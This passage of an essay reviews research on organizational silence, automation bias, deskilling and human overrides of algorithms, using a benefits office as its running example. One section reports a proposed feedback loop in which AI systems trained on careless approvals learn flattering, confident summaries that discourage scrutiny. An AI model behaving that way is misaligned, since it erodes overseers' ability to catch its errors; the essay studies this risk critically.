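In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed that silence across a whole organization starts with managers who dislike negative feedback and believe that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that dissent is unhealthy. In their theory, such managers keep decisions to themselves and build few channels for criticism. Employees come to believe that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and because they learn this from one another, someone can believe it without ever having tried to speak up. In interviews that Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published in 2003, 85% of 40 employees said they had at least once felt unable to raise a problem with a boss.

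Both lines of research suggest that silence could spread faster than objectors leave, because each departure also takes an ally from someone who stays. No study of AI appears to have tested this, but some arithmetic shows how large the effect might be.

Suppose the office's 100 reviewers work in 20 teams of five, and 20 reviewers are objectors, spread among the teams at random. An objector has no ally if none of her four teammates is an objector, which has a probability of

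(80 × 79 × 78 × 77) / (99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 42%.

Now suppose that 10 objectors leave, the office replaces them with people who never object, and each remaining objector sees a fault she could raise in front of her team. One row of the table uses Asch's rates, with a lone objector giving in 37% of the time and an objector with an ally giving in 9% of the time. The last row assumes that a lone objector never speaks up.

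| | 20 objectors | 10 objectors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectors without an ally | 42% | 68% | |
| Objectors who speak up, at Asch's rates | 15.8 | 7.2 | 54% |
| Objectors who speak up, if lone ones never do | 11.6 | 3.2 | 72% |

The number of objectors falls by half in both cases. At Asch's rates, the number who speak up falls by only slightly more, so losing allies adds little to the direct loss of people. The effect is large only if being alone nearly always silences an objector. That may be more realistic in a workplace, where disagreeing can do lasting damage, than in a laboratory, where the student will never see the others again. The table also doesn't account for the fact that an objector who keeps quiet is no help to her colleagues as an ally.

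Group pressure discourages people from raising faults in front of others. A reviewer usually enters an override alone, where her colleagues can't see it, so the pressure should reduce fault reports more than overrides. An office could therefore keep a steady override rate while its staff stopped mentioning the system's faults.

### Loyalty to a team

Close-knit teams can also make people more willing to report wrongdoing. Bergemann and Aven's *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (2023) uses a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees in 24 departments and agencies. Nearly 3,000 of them knew of wrongdoing by another government employee, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *In Organizations, Group Dynamics Influence Individuals’ Likelihood of Blowing the Whistle* (2022).

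Employees in more cohesive groups were less likely to report wrongdoing by a member of their own group, but more likely to report wrongdoing by an outsider. Bergemann and Aven attribute the first result to loyalty and a wish to protect the group's reputation, and the second to the expectation that teammates will help if anyone retaliates. The same pattern appeared in what the full sample said they would do, and in an experiment where nearly 300 other people read about invented cases.

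The survey data can't prove that cohesion caused the difference, and members of a close group may also be slower to see a friend's conduct as wrongdoing. The survey didn't cover AI either. But if its pattern holds for faulty AI systems, closeness among reviewers may make them more willing to report faults in a system they see as something the IT department bought. It could make them less willing if a popular teammate helped design the system.

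A team that loses half its members in a year is probably less cohesive afterwards, whether or not those who left were objectors. The remaining members may then hesitate to report faults in a system that outsiders introduced, even though Janis would have seen less danger of groupthink in such a team.

### Does a machine silence people as a boss does?

The pressure in all of these studies came from people. Staff might find an AI decision-maker less intimidating than a human superior because they needn't worry about embarrassing it, or more discouraging because they see no way to persuade it.

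On obedience, the evidence favors the first view. In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Participants followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including when money was at stake. How much of a mind participants thought the supervisor had partly explained the difference. Their general tendency to comply without dissent also mattered.

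These results are encouraging for staff who receive a plainly unethical order. But a wrong recommendation in the benefits office usually looks like a routine refusal, so the reviewer has to work out that it is wrong before she can resist it.

Speaking up is closer to what premise 3 describes. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues asked people in China to imagine working under either an algorithm or a human manager that controlled their tasks, appraisals and pay. Participants then rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to criticize a plan or work process their leader had drawn up. In the first study, with 186 people, the average was 7.13 for the algorithm and 6.70 for the human. In the second, with 198 people, the gap was larger for a problem of dividing up work (7.15 against 6.26), but there was no reliable gap for a conflict between colleagues.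 In the third, with 453 people, the difference was largely explained by psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak without being punished.

In each scenario the leader had just asked the staff for their opinions, so participants may have thought the algorithm could change its plan. Few benefits systems prompt reviewers for their opinions of the system.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said in public with what they thought, which neither set of experiments above did. Its 165 participants, including a control group, answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some joined a video call with six actors who agreed on answers that most people would reject. Others heard answers from what they believed was an AI, with or without a short justification. Each participant answered aloud and then wrote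 an answer on a private form.

With the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. One participant explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." But the AI that gave reasons changed people's answers about as much as the human majority did. People seem to have hidden their disagreement from the human group, but to have changed even their private written answers in response to the AI's arguments. If that happened in an office, reviewers would have few hidden objections because they would have come to agree with the system.

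The experiment compared six people with one AI. In Asch's experiment, a single human opponent also had almost no effect, so the small gap between spoken and written answers may be due as much to there being only one AI as to its being a machine. The AI also had no power over anyone.

In one experiment, observers were as likely to report an unethical instruction given to an AI agent as an equally unethical one given to a human. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) used a game about reporting dice rolls, in which dishonest reports earned money at a charity's expense. One person told either a human or an AI agent how far to put profit above accuracy. Three hundred observers could then pay to flag the instruction, which gave that person's gain to the charity. Observers flagged worse instructions more often. People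 gave worse instructions to AI agents, so observers flagged those more often overall, which was enough to cancel the extra harm.

The AI in this game took orders and had no authority, so the result provides little evidence about silence under an AI superior. It suggests that people don't excuse misconduct just because it passes through a machine, at least when objecting costs them a small sum known in advance.

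### Workers who already have an algorithm for a boss

Drivers and couriers who work through apps come closest to having an algorithm as a real boss. *Voice in the algorithmic era* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 260 food-delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers in China. Those who felt more controlled by the platform's algorithm said they made more suggestions (correlation 0.46). This link was statistically mediated by a belief that the algorithm was fair, and it was stronger among workers who thought the platform valued their advice.

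The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show that control leads people to speak up. Some of its questions also overlap. The fairness scale includes an item on whether workers have been able to express their views about the algorithm's procedures, which is nearly the same as whether they speak up. The control scale includes the statement that the algorithm assigns work "intelligently", which contented workers are more likely to agree with.

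Liang and colleagues also interviewed 22 riders and drivers, whose accounts were much bleaker. One rider said a station manager had told him to confirm a delivery that had not reached the customer. The platform fined him 400 yuan after the customer complained, and he left before anyone had sorted it out. A driver said of phoning the platform, "Sometimes I cannot even be bothered to call anymore". Several felt too old to find other work or had families to support. The researchers call the result "collective silence".

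The interviews, though few, are probably the better evidence for premise 3 because they describe actual attempts to complain and what came of them. They fit Morrison and Milliken's theory closely, except that these workers talked more about futility than about danger. This suggests that people can stay silent about an algorithm they don't fear if complaining changes nothing.

### How far the scenarios carry over

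Participants in the studies by Wang and colleagues rated their willingness to criticize even a human boss at between 6.3 and 7.0 out of 9. If real employees were that outspoken, organizational silence would hardly be a problem. Speaking up in an imaginary job carries no risk, so these ratings are weak evidence of how much anyone would say at work.

The ranking may be more reliable than the level. People plausibly do find a machine less threatening than a manager, and the experiments by Lanz and colleagues and by Venerina and colleagues point the same way. But workers seldom have that choice. At naviHealth, the algorithm produced the projection, and human managers set the target and demanded explanations. In the benefits office too, a reviewer who disputes the system's output has to raise it with people, some of whom may have chosen the system. No published experiment seems to have made the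 comparison that matters, between a manager with such a system and the same manager without one.

Tamme and Levin (2026), in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, propose a randomized trial with about 2,000 consultants. Some would talk each week to an AI system that collects their concerns, others would have a human coach and surveys, and a third group would have neither. Tamme and Levin have published no results. The trial could show whether staff confide in an AI system, but not whether they would contradict an AI decision-maker, because the system would not decide cases.

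### Dissenters by appointment

Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that asking someone to play devil's advocate is a poor substitute for the objectors an office has lost. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the design of one experiment. Each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two others also preferred a low sum. In some groups, another member argued for a high sum, using the same words whether participants were told that this was the member's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

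Afterwards participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly made them think of more reasons for the view they already held, while the real dissenter made them think more widely. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then varied whether the group knew what the devil's advocate really believed, and counted and graded people's solutions. The authentic dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including one arguing for a sincerely held view. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

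These experiments measured how people think, not whether they reach the right decision. An appointed critic may also be better than none. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that simply took an expert's advice, roughly as reviewers do with a system they trust. Still, if authenticity matters this much, assigning someone to challenge the system won't make up for losing real objectors, and the office would do better to keep them.

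### Private and independent channels

Asking for opinions in private addresses the difference that Venerina and colleagues measured. If people hide their views from a group, a form that only one person reads will reveal many of those views. The office could anonymously ask every reviewer each month whether the system has a fault that management should know about, and publish the totals. A reviewer who believed she was alone might learn that 14 others had the same doubt. Asch's results suggest that even one other person would help, though nobody appears to have tried this with an AI system.

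Collecting judgments independently prevents group pressure. Two reviewers could each assess a disputed file without knowing the other's answer or identity. In meetings, team members could write down their concerns before the most senior person speaks.

Anonymity protects people less when a report is detailed. If only three reviewers handle seasonal workers, a report about seasonal workers' earnings could only have come from one of those three. Leaving out the details makes the report safer to send but easier to dismiss. The Federal Circuit took the Veterans Affairs fellow's disclosures seriously largely because they were specific. A reasonable compromise is a channel run by someone outside the managers' chain of command, such as an ombudsman who knows the reporter's name and keeps it secret.

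None of this helps much if nobody acts on the concerns people raise. Tamme and Levin cite a study of 555 suggestions and concerns that employees raised over four years in an organization with a formal process for tracking them. The organization acted on about 71% of them, and on 83% of those it treated as urgent. By contrast, a driver for the ride-hailing company Didi told Liang and colleagues that he thought the company's occasional questionnaires were useless, and that after a while he mostly stopped answering them.

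## Deference and lost skill among those who stay

Confidential questionnaires and ombudsmen can only collect doubts that reviewers have. A reviewer who would have disputed a recommendation three years ago may now see nothing wrong with it, although nobody has threatened her and the system still makes the same mistakes. This is the second half of premise 3, that those who stay notice less. Automation bias, complacency, approval fatigue or loss of skill can cause people to stop noticing mistakes.

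### Four ways to stop noticing

Suppose the benefits system recommends refusing a seasonal worker's claim because it treated summer wages as year-round income. The wage record in the file shows the mistake.

A reviewer with *automation bias* reads the wage record but gives it too little weight because the system has already recommended a refusal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. The reviewer would make an error of commission by refusing the seasonal worker, and an error of omission by overlooking a supplement that the applicant qualifies for but the system never mentioned.

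*Complacency* means checking less than the system's error rate warrants. A complacent reviewer doesn't open the wage record, because the last 200 recommendations were fine. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitoring a simulated aircraft caught far fewer failures of an automated system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The problem disappeared when monitoring was their only task. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which explains both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention.

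*Approval fatigue* comes from the number of decisions a person has to make. Mitchell and colleagues describe it among users of AI agents, which ask for permission so often that people stop reading the requests. A tired reviewer might check her first 30 files carefully and approve the last 30 without reading them. Fatigue doesn't always lead to agreement, though. In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that each additional computer reminder in a visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one, presumably because ignoring a reminder was easier than acting on it. Tired reviewers will probably agree with the system if confirming its decision takes one click and overriding it requires filling out a form.

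In a case of *loss of skill*, the reviewer reads the wage record carefully but no longer remembers how to spread seasonal earnings over a year, because the system has done it for her since it was introduced.

An office could look for each of these separately, provided that reviewers can answer in confidence:

| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Give reviewers similar files with and without a wrong recommendation, and compare their answers |
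| Complacency | Check whether reviewers opened the document that shows the error |
| Approval fatigue | Compare the errors they notice early and late in a shift, or before and after a break |
| Loss of skill | Give rested reviewers files without any recommendation, and compare the results with those from before the system arrived |

A silent reviewer would do well on all four tests, because she sees the error but doesn't report it. Some experiments don't distinguish her from a reviewer who misses the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they held more favorable views of AI. The effect of favorable views looks like automation bias, but when correcting took extra effort, some people may have seen the error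 and not bothered to fix it.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 hard two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student's group, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. After each conversation, students could change their answer before seeing the correct one.

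Students learned to follow the always-wrong model less often. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. But on the fifth question, which was one the student had been unsure about, they switched 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected from chance switching. Wrong answers were more persuasive when they came from a model with a good record. When a model had been right four times and then argued for a wrong answer, students switched to it in 96% of cases, although only 24 students were in that position.

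Feedback mostly determined whether people relied more on a right model than on a wrong one. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who learned the correct answers accepted a consistently right model's position 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one's 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people relied on the wrong model at least as much as on the right one. The benefits office is closer to the condition without feedback, since a reviewer rarely hears what became of an applicant she refused.

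Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested professionals rather than students, and gave them simple suggestions instead of a model that was trying to persuade them. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

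The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so these figures combine the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that measured the harm separately. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI advice.

Advice can also remove the uncertainty that would make someone ask for help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in five experiments that access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. The answers people gave instead were more often incorrect, and people felt more confident. Rewards for accuracy only partly restored their caution. In the benefits office, "I don't know" would mean passing a file to a senior colleague, so the office could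 lose this second check without anyone deciding to drop it.

### The colonoscopy studies

All of these experiments measured people while they had the advice in front of them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without it. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an image-recognition system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days and not on others. The study covered 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without the system in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

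| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result was similar after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed when the clinics introduced AI. They did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period (1,382 compared with 795), partly because Poland had suspended its screening program and they could take more patients from the waiting list. In comments that Science Media Centre Spain (2025) republished from its UK counterpart, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The results with AI give this some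 support, because randomized trials have found that such systems raise detection by about 8 points, yet doctors using the AI found no more than they had without it a few months earlier. A change in workload or patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the unassisted comparison groups had also become worse.

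Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused, which sounds more like complacency carrying over to days without AI than lost skill. They had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have helped to distinguish the two.

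A later study found no such decline. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using a detection system, while using it, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of cases before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the system. After its removal their rate was 36.3%, which was not reliably different from their original rate.

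The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a modest decline, and it used a different measure. Neither study tested whether doctors could catch the AI's mistakes, but someone who misses polyps without help is unlikely to notice when the AI misses them.

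There is better evidence of forgetting from an older technology. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade. When their employer withdrew it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

New staff may never acquire the skill. Lenharo also reports an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is what an overseer has to do. But the engineers used the assistant for only an hour or so, which is weak evidence about the effects over a career. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko,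 Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI detection went on to do better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, though it covered only six doctors.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities needed to do it. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that a sensible plan means sensible actions. With little to do between approvals, she loses track of what the agent is doing. She also gets less practice at the underlying task, so she becomes less able to judge the agent's work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial automation, where operators have to take over in the hardest cases despite having had little practice.

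There is good experimental evidence that people over-rely on wrong advice. Approval fatigue among programmers is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from early studies and programmers' own accounts. The evidence for lost skill is more mixed, as the colonoscopy studies show. A 2014 simulator study of 16 airline pilots by Stephen Casner and colleagues found that skill at handling the controls mostly survived long use of automation. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, which make up almost all of a benefits reviewer's work. They had difficulty, for example, keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, and they seemed to do worse on mental tasks if their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

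Mitchell and colleagues then propose a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the system may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which make scrutiny even harder. For example, the vendor of the benefits system might try two versions of its explanations and keep the one that leads reviewers to override fewer decisions. This could select the clearer explanation if reviewers are alert, but if they are tired, it could select the one that discourages them from opening the file.

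This loop is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". There is evidence for some of its parts. People prefer models that flatter them, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites another experiment, in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations whether they were right or wrong. But Mitchell and colleagues cite no case of an agent that became harder to oversee because its developer trained it on careless approvals. They note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead of people, which makes human correction less effective. That shift should also weaken this loop, because careless human approvals would matter less.

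They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that an agent acts while the user is still trying to follow it, and that agents are improving faster than research on how to supervise them. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest a further difficulty, because people adapted only when somebody told them the right answers.

### People who trust algorithms too little

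Many people instead defer too little to models. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, on questions such as how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They seemed to lose confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

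Aversion to AI advice can still outweigh automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task in which they could change their answer after seeing an AI recommendation. Switching to a wrong recommendation was fairly rare, at 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and people in both samples rejected correct advice significantly more often. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it did not measure how often people overlook what an AI fails to flag.

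Aversion to an algorithm seems to depend on seeing it fail. The forecasts in Dietvorst's experiments had known outcomes, but a wrongful refusal of benefits usually stays hidden. Reviewers could therefore keep trusting a system that they would abandon if they saw its mistakes. If most of them did react like Dietvorst's participants, the benefits office would have too many objections rather than too few.

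People also differ a great deal. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking resisted persuasion best. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found far less automation bias among those with more training (an odds ratio of 0.09), though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few residents. Of the 13 Norwegian doctors, six found fewer polyps after using AI, five found more, and two stayed about the same.

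Experts can catch a current language model's errors too. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, an experimental medical model from Google. The cardiologists judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant fabrications. They usually spotted these, and working with the model led to fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure comes from their own reports, so it may leave out fabrications that sounded right to them. Still, the trial shows that overseers don't always defer when they know the subject and have reason to be on guard.

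### When a human check gives false reassurance

Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the evidence did not support them, because people could not reliably provide the oversight required. Green also argues that such policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a controversial system by pointing to the person who checks its output. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, usually a junior employee with little influence over the design.

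The director of the benefits office could truthfully tell critics that a person approves every refusal, and politicians and journalists might then investigate no further. If the reviewers have stopped noticing errors, it would have been safer to have no reviewers and admit that the system decides alone, at least if admitting this had led to outside scrutiny.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. Other researchers reply that oversight fails because organizations design it badly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They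 preferred to learn where the AI was weak and focus on those answers, or to settle the borderline cases. They also wanted a clear role and contact with other overseers.

These workshops show what people want from oversight, not how many errors they would catch with it. Experiments support some design changes, such as having people decide before they see the AI's advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, so a vendor competing for customers might leave them out.

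The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Green would accept oversight that an agency had shown to work. The benefits office could find out whether oversight works for its own system by testing its reviewers before launch, though few agencies seem to have done this.

### Keeping the skill

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. If a file takes three times as long without the system, doing every tenth file by hand would increase a reviewer's workload by 20%, but it would also let the office compare those decisions with what the system would have recommended.

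Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, but the Polish study is a reason for caution. After the system arrived, its doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, more unassisted practice than most employers would pay for, and their unassisted detection still fell. If the AI was responsible, rotation alone did not protect them. Perhaps practice needs feedback to be useful, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually isn't told.

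**Practice on known errors** provides that feedback. An office that plants errors to measure performance can also show the reviewer the right answer immediately after each one. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students became noticeably harder to mislead within four conversations, but their adviser was wrong every time. A reviewer whose system errs in 5% of cases would handle about 80 ordinary files before seeing four mistakes, and might recognize none of them. A practice set can present four mistakes in an afternoon. It should also include plenty of sound recommendations, and the office should tell reviewers the system's real error rate, or they may start to distrust good advice.

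Not every lost skill is worth this effort. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, recalls worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they seldom need to, because the newer methods can handle many of the complications. Similarly, a benefits office may not need reviewers who can do long division, but it needs some who can work out a seasonal worker's income for as long as the system might get it wrong.

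An office could also have some reviewers judge cases separately from the system. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgments gave more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. A reviewer would decide the case without seeing the system's recommendation, so she could not defer to it and would keep practicing. A second reviewer would look at any file on which she and the system disagreed. But the office would save little of the labor it bought the system to save, so it would probably have to reserve this for the most important decisions, such as refusals.

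## When losing objectors makes decisions worse

Planting errors and having people process files by hand are worth the effort only if people's objections tend to be right. Premise 4 is that some of the objections an organization loses were right more often than the decisions they disputed. The best reason not to worry about losing objectors is that many overrides are mistakes. If people mostly override a system when they shouldn't, an office that drives out its most frequent objectors will make better decisions.

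### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-center work. The companies introduced an online questionnaire for job applicants, and a statistical formula used the answers to rate each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). Hiring managers saw the rating but could still choose whom they liked.

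Workers in these jobs typically left after about three months, including several weeks of paid training, so the economists judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The test lengthened the average stay by about 25%. The economists then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Among the 445 managers, when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired had stays 6–7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better hires.

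The economists couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because green applicants turned the job down. But the result held when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also compared the red applicants who were hired with better-rated people from the same pool whom the manager passed over and hired later. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Managers don't seem to have accepted shorter service to get faster workers, because among the one-quarter of hires with output data, more exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour.

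These managers seldom supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues also caution that a manager's impressions may be more valuable in skilled jobs, and that some managers in the study may have had useful knowledge that a strict rule would waste.

### Bail judges who beat the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which reflects even worse on objectors. The study covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020, and the algorithm was a points-based risk score. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

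A lenient judge will usually see more missed court dates and new arrests than a strict one, even if both judge risk equally well. The economists therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The economists estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. The defendants the judges jailed were therefore safer, on average, than those they released.

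The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others. They had similar experience and politics but were less likely to be former police officers. Both groups used the facts behind the risk score in much the same way, but they used other information differently. The less skilled judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. They were also more lenient than the skilled judges towards defendants with warning signs that did predict it.

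The less skilled judges also overreacted to news. After they heard a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for the next defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The skilled judges' rate barely changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the skilled ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money problems, and less on race.

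Because override rates didn't predict skill, a court that removed its most frequent overriders would probably keep about the same proportion of good judges. Misconduct would still tend to fall, since the average override did harm. The same policy would have worked even better in the hiring study, where the frequent overriders were also worse decision-makers.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

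Both of those systems worked as designed, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined one that malfunctioned. In August 2016, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a statistical tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. Staff used the score to help decide whether to investigate. A glitch caused the tool to read some records as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores.

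Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their extra concern seems to have been justified, since social workers who visited the under-scored families accepted more than half of them for services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call that the tool had flagged as high-risk, but they still resisted some false alarms, investigating 57% of the calls flagged by mistake compared with 66% of all flagged calls. Outside the highest range of scores, though, they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

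The staff may never have realized the scores were wrong. They could form their own view because they had listened to the caller and could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. If not, an office that loses its longer-serving staff can't easily replace their knowledge.

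The bail judges' poor average therefore doesn't show how useful a person is when a system breaks down. Some breakdowns are also easy to spot. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention two in *Believing in Analytics*: pricing software that listed a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost small sellers up to £100,000 each. Stopping the second failure could by itself have justified employing someone for the year, even if they had also made many poor overrides.

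### Experiments with price overrides

All the evidence so far comes from records of what people happened to do. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) randomized which price overrides took effect in two experiments at Zalando, a large online fashion retailer. Zalando's algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Managers who follow fashion trends can lower the price further, but they apply the same discount in every country.

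The company can rank these overrides in advance by comparing the profit margin it expects at the manager's price with the margin it expects at the algorithm's price. The first experiment lasted 15 days and blocked only overrides from the worse half of the ranking. Profit on those products rose by 237%, even though revenue fell by 60%. The second lasted 13 days, drew on a range of about 650,000 products, and blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue on the products that managers had tried to reprice fell by 38%, and profit did not reliably change. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, so the blanket ban stopped good decisions along with bad ones.

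Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, and two weeks may be too short to show what happens to stock that managers wanted to clear. But the experiments are the most direct evidence available on how blocking all objections differs from blocking only bad ones.

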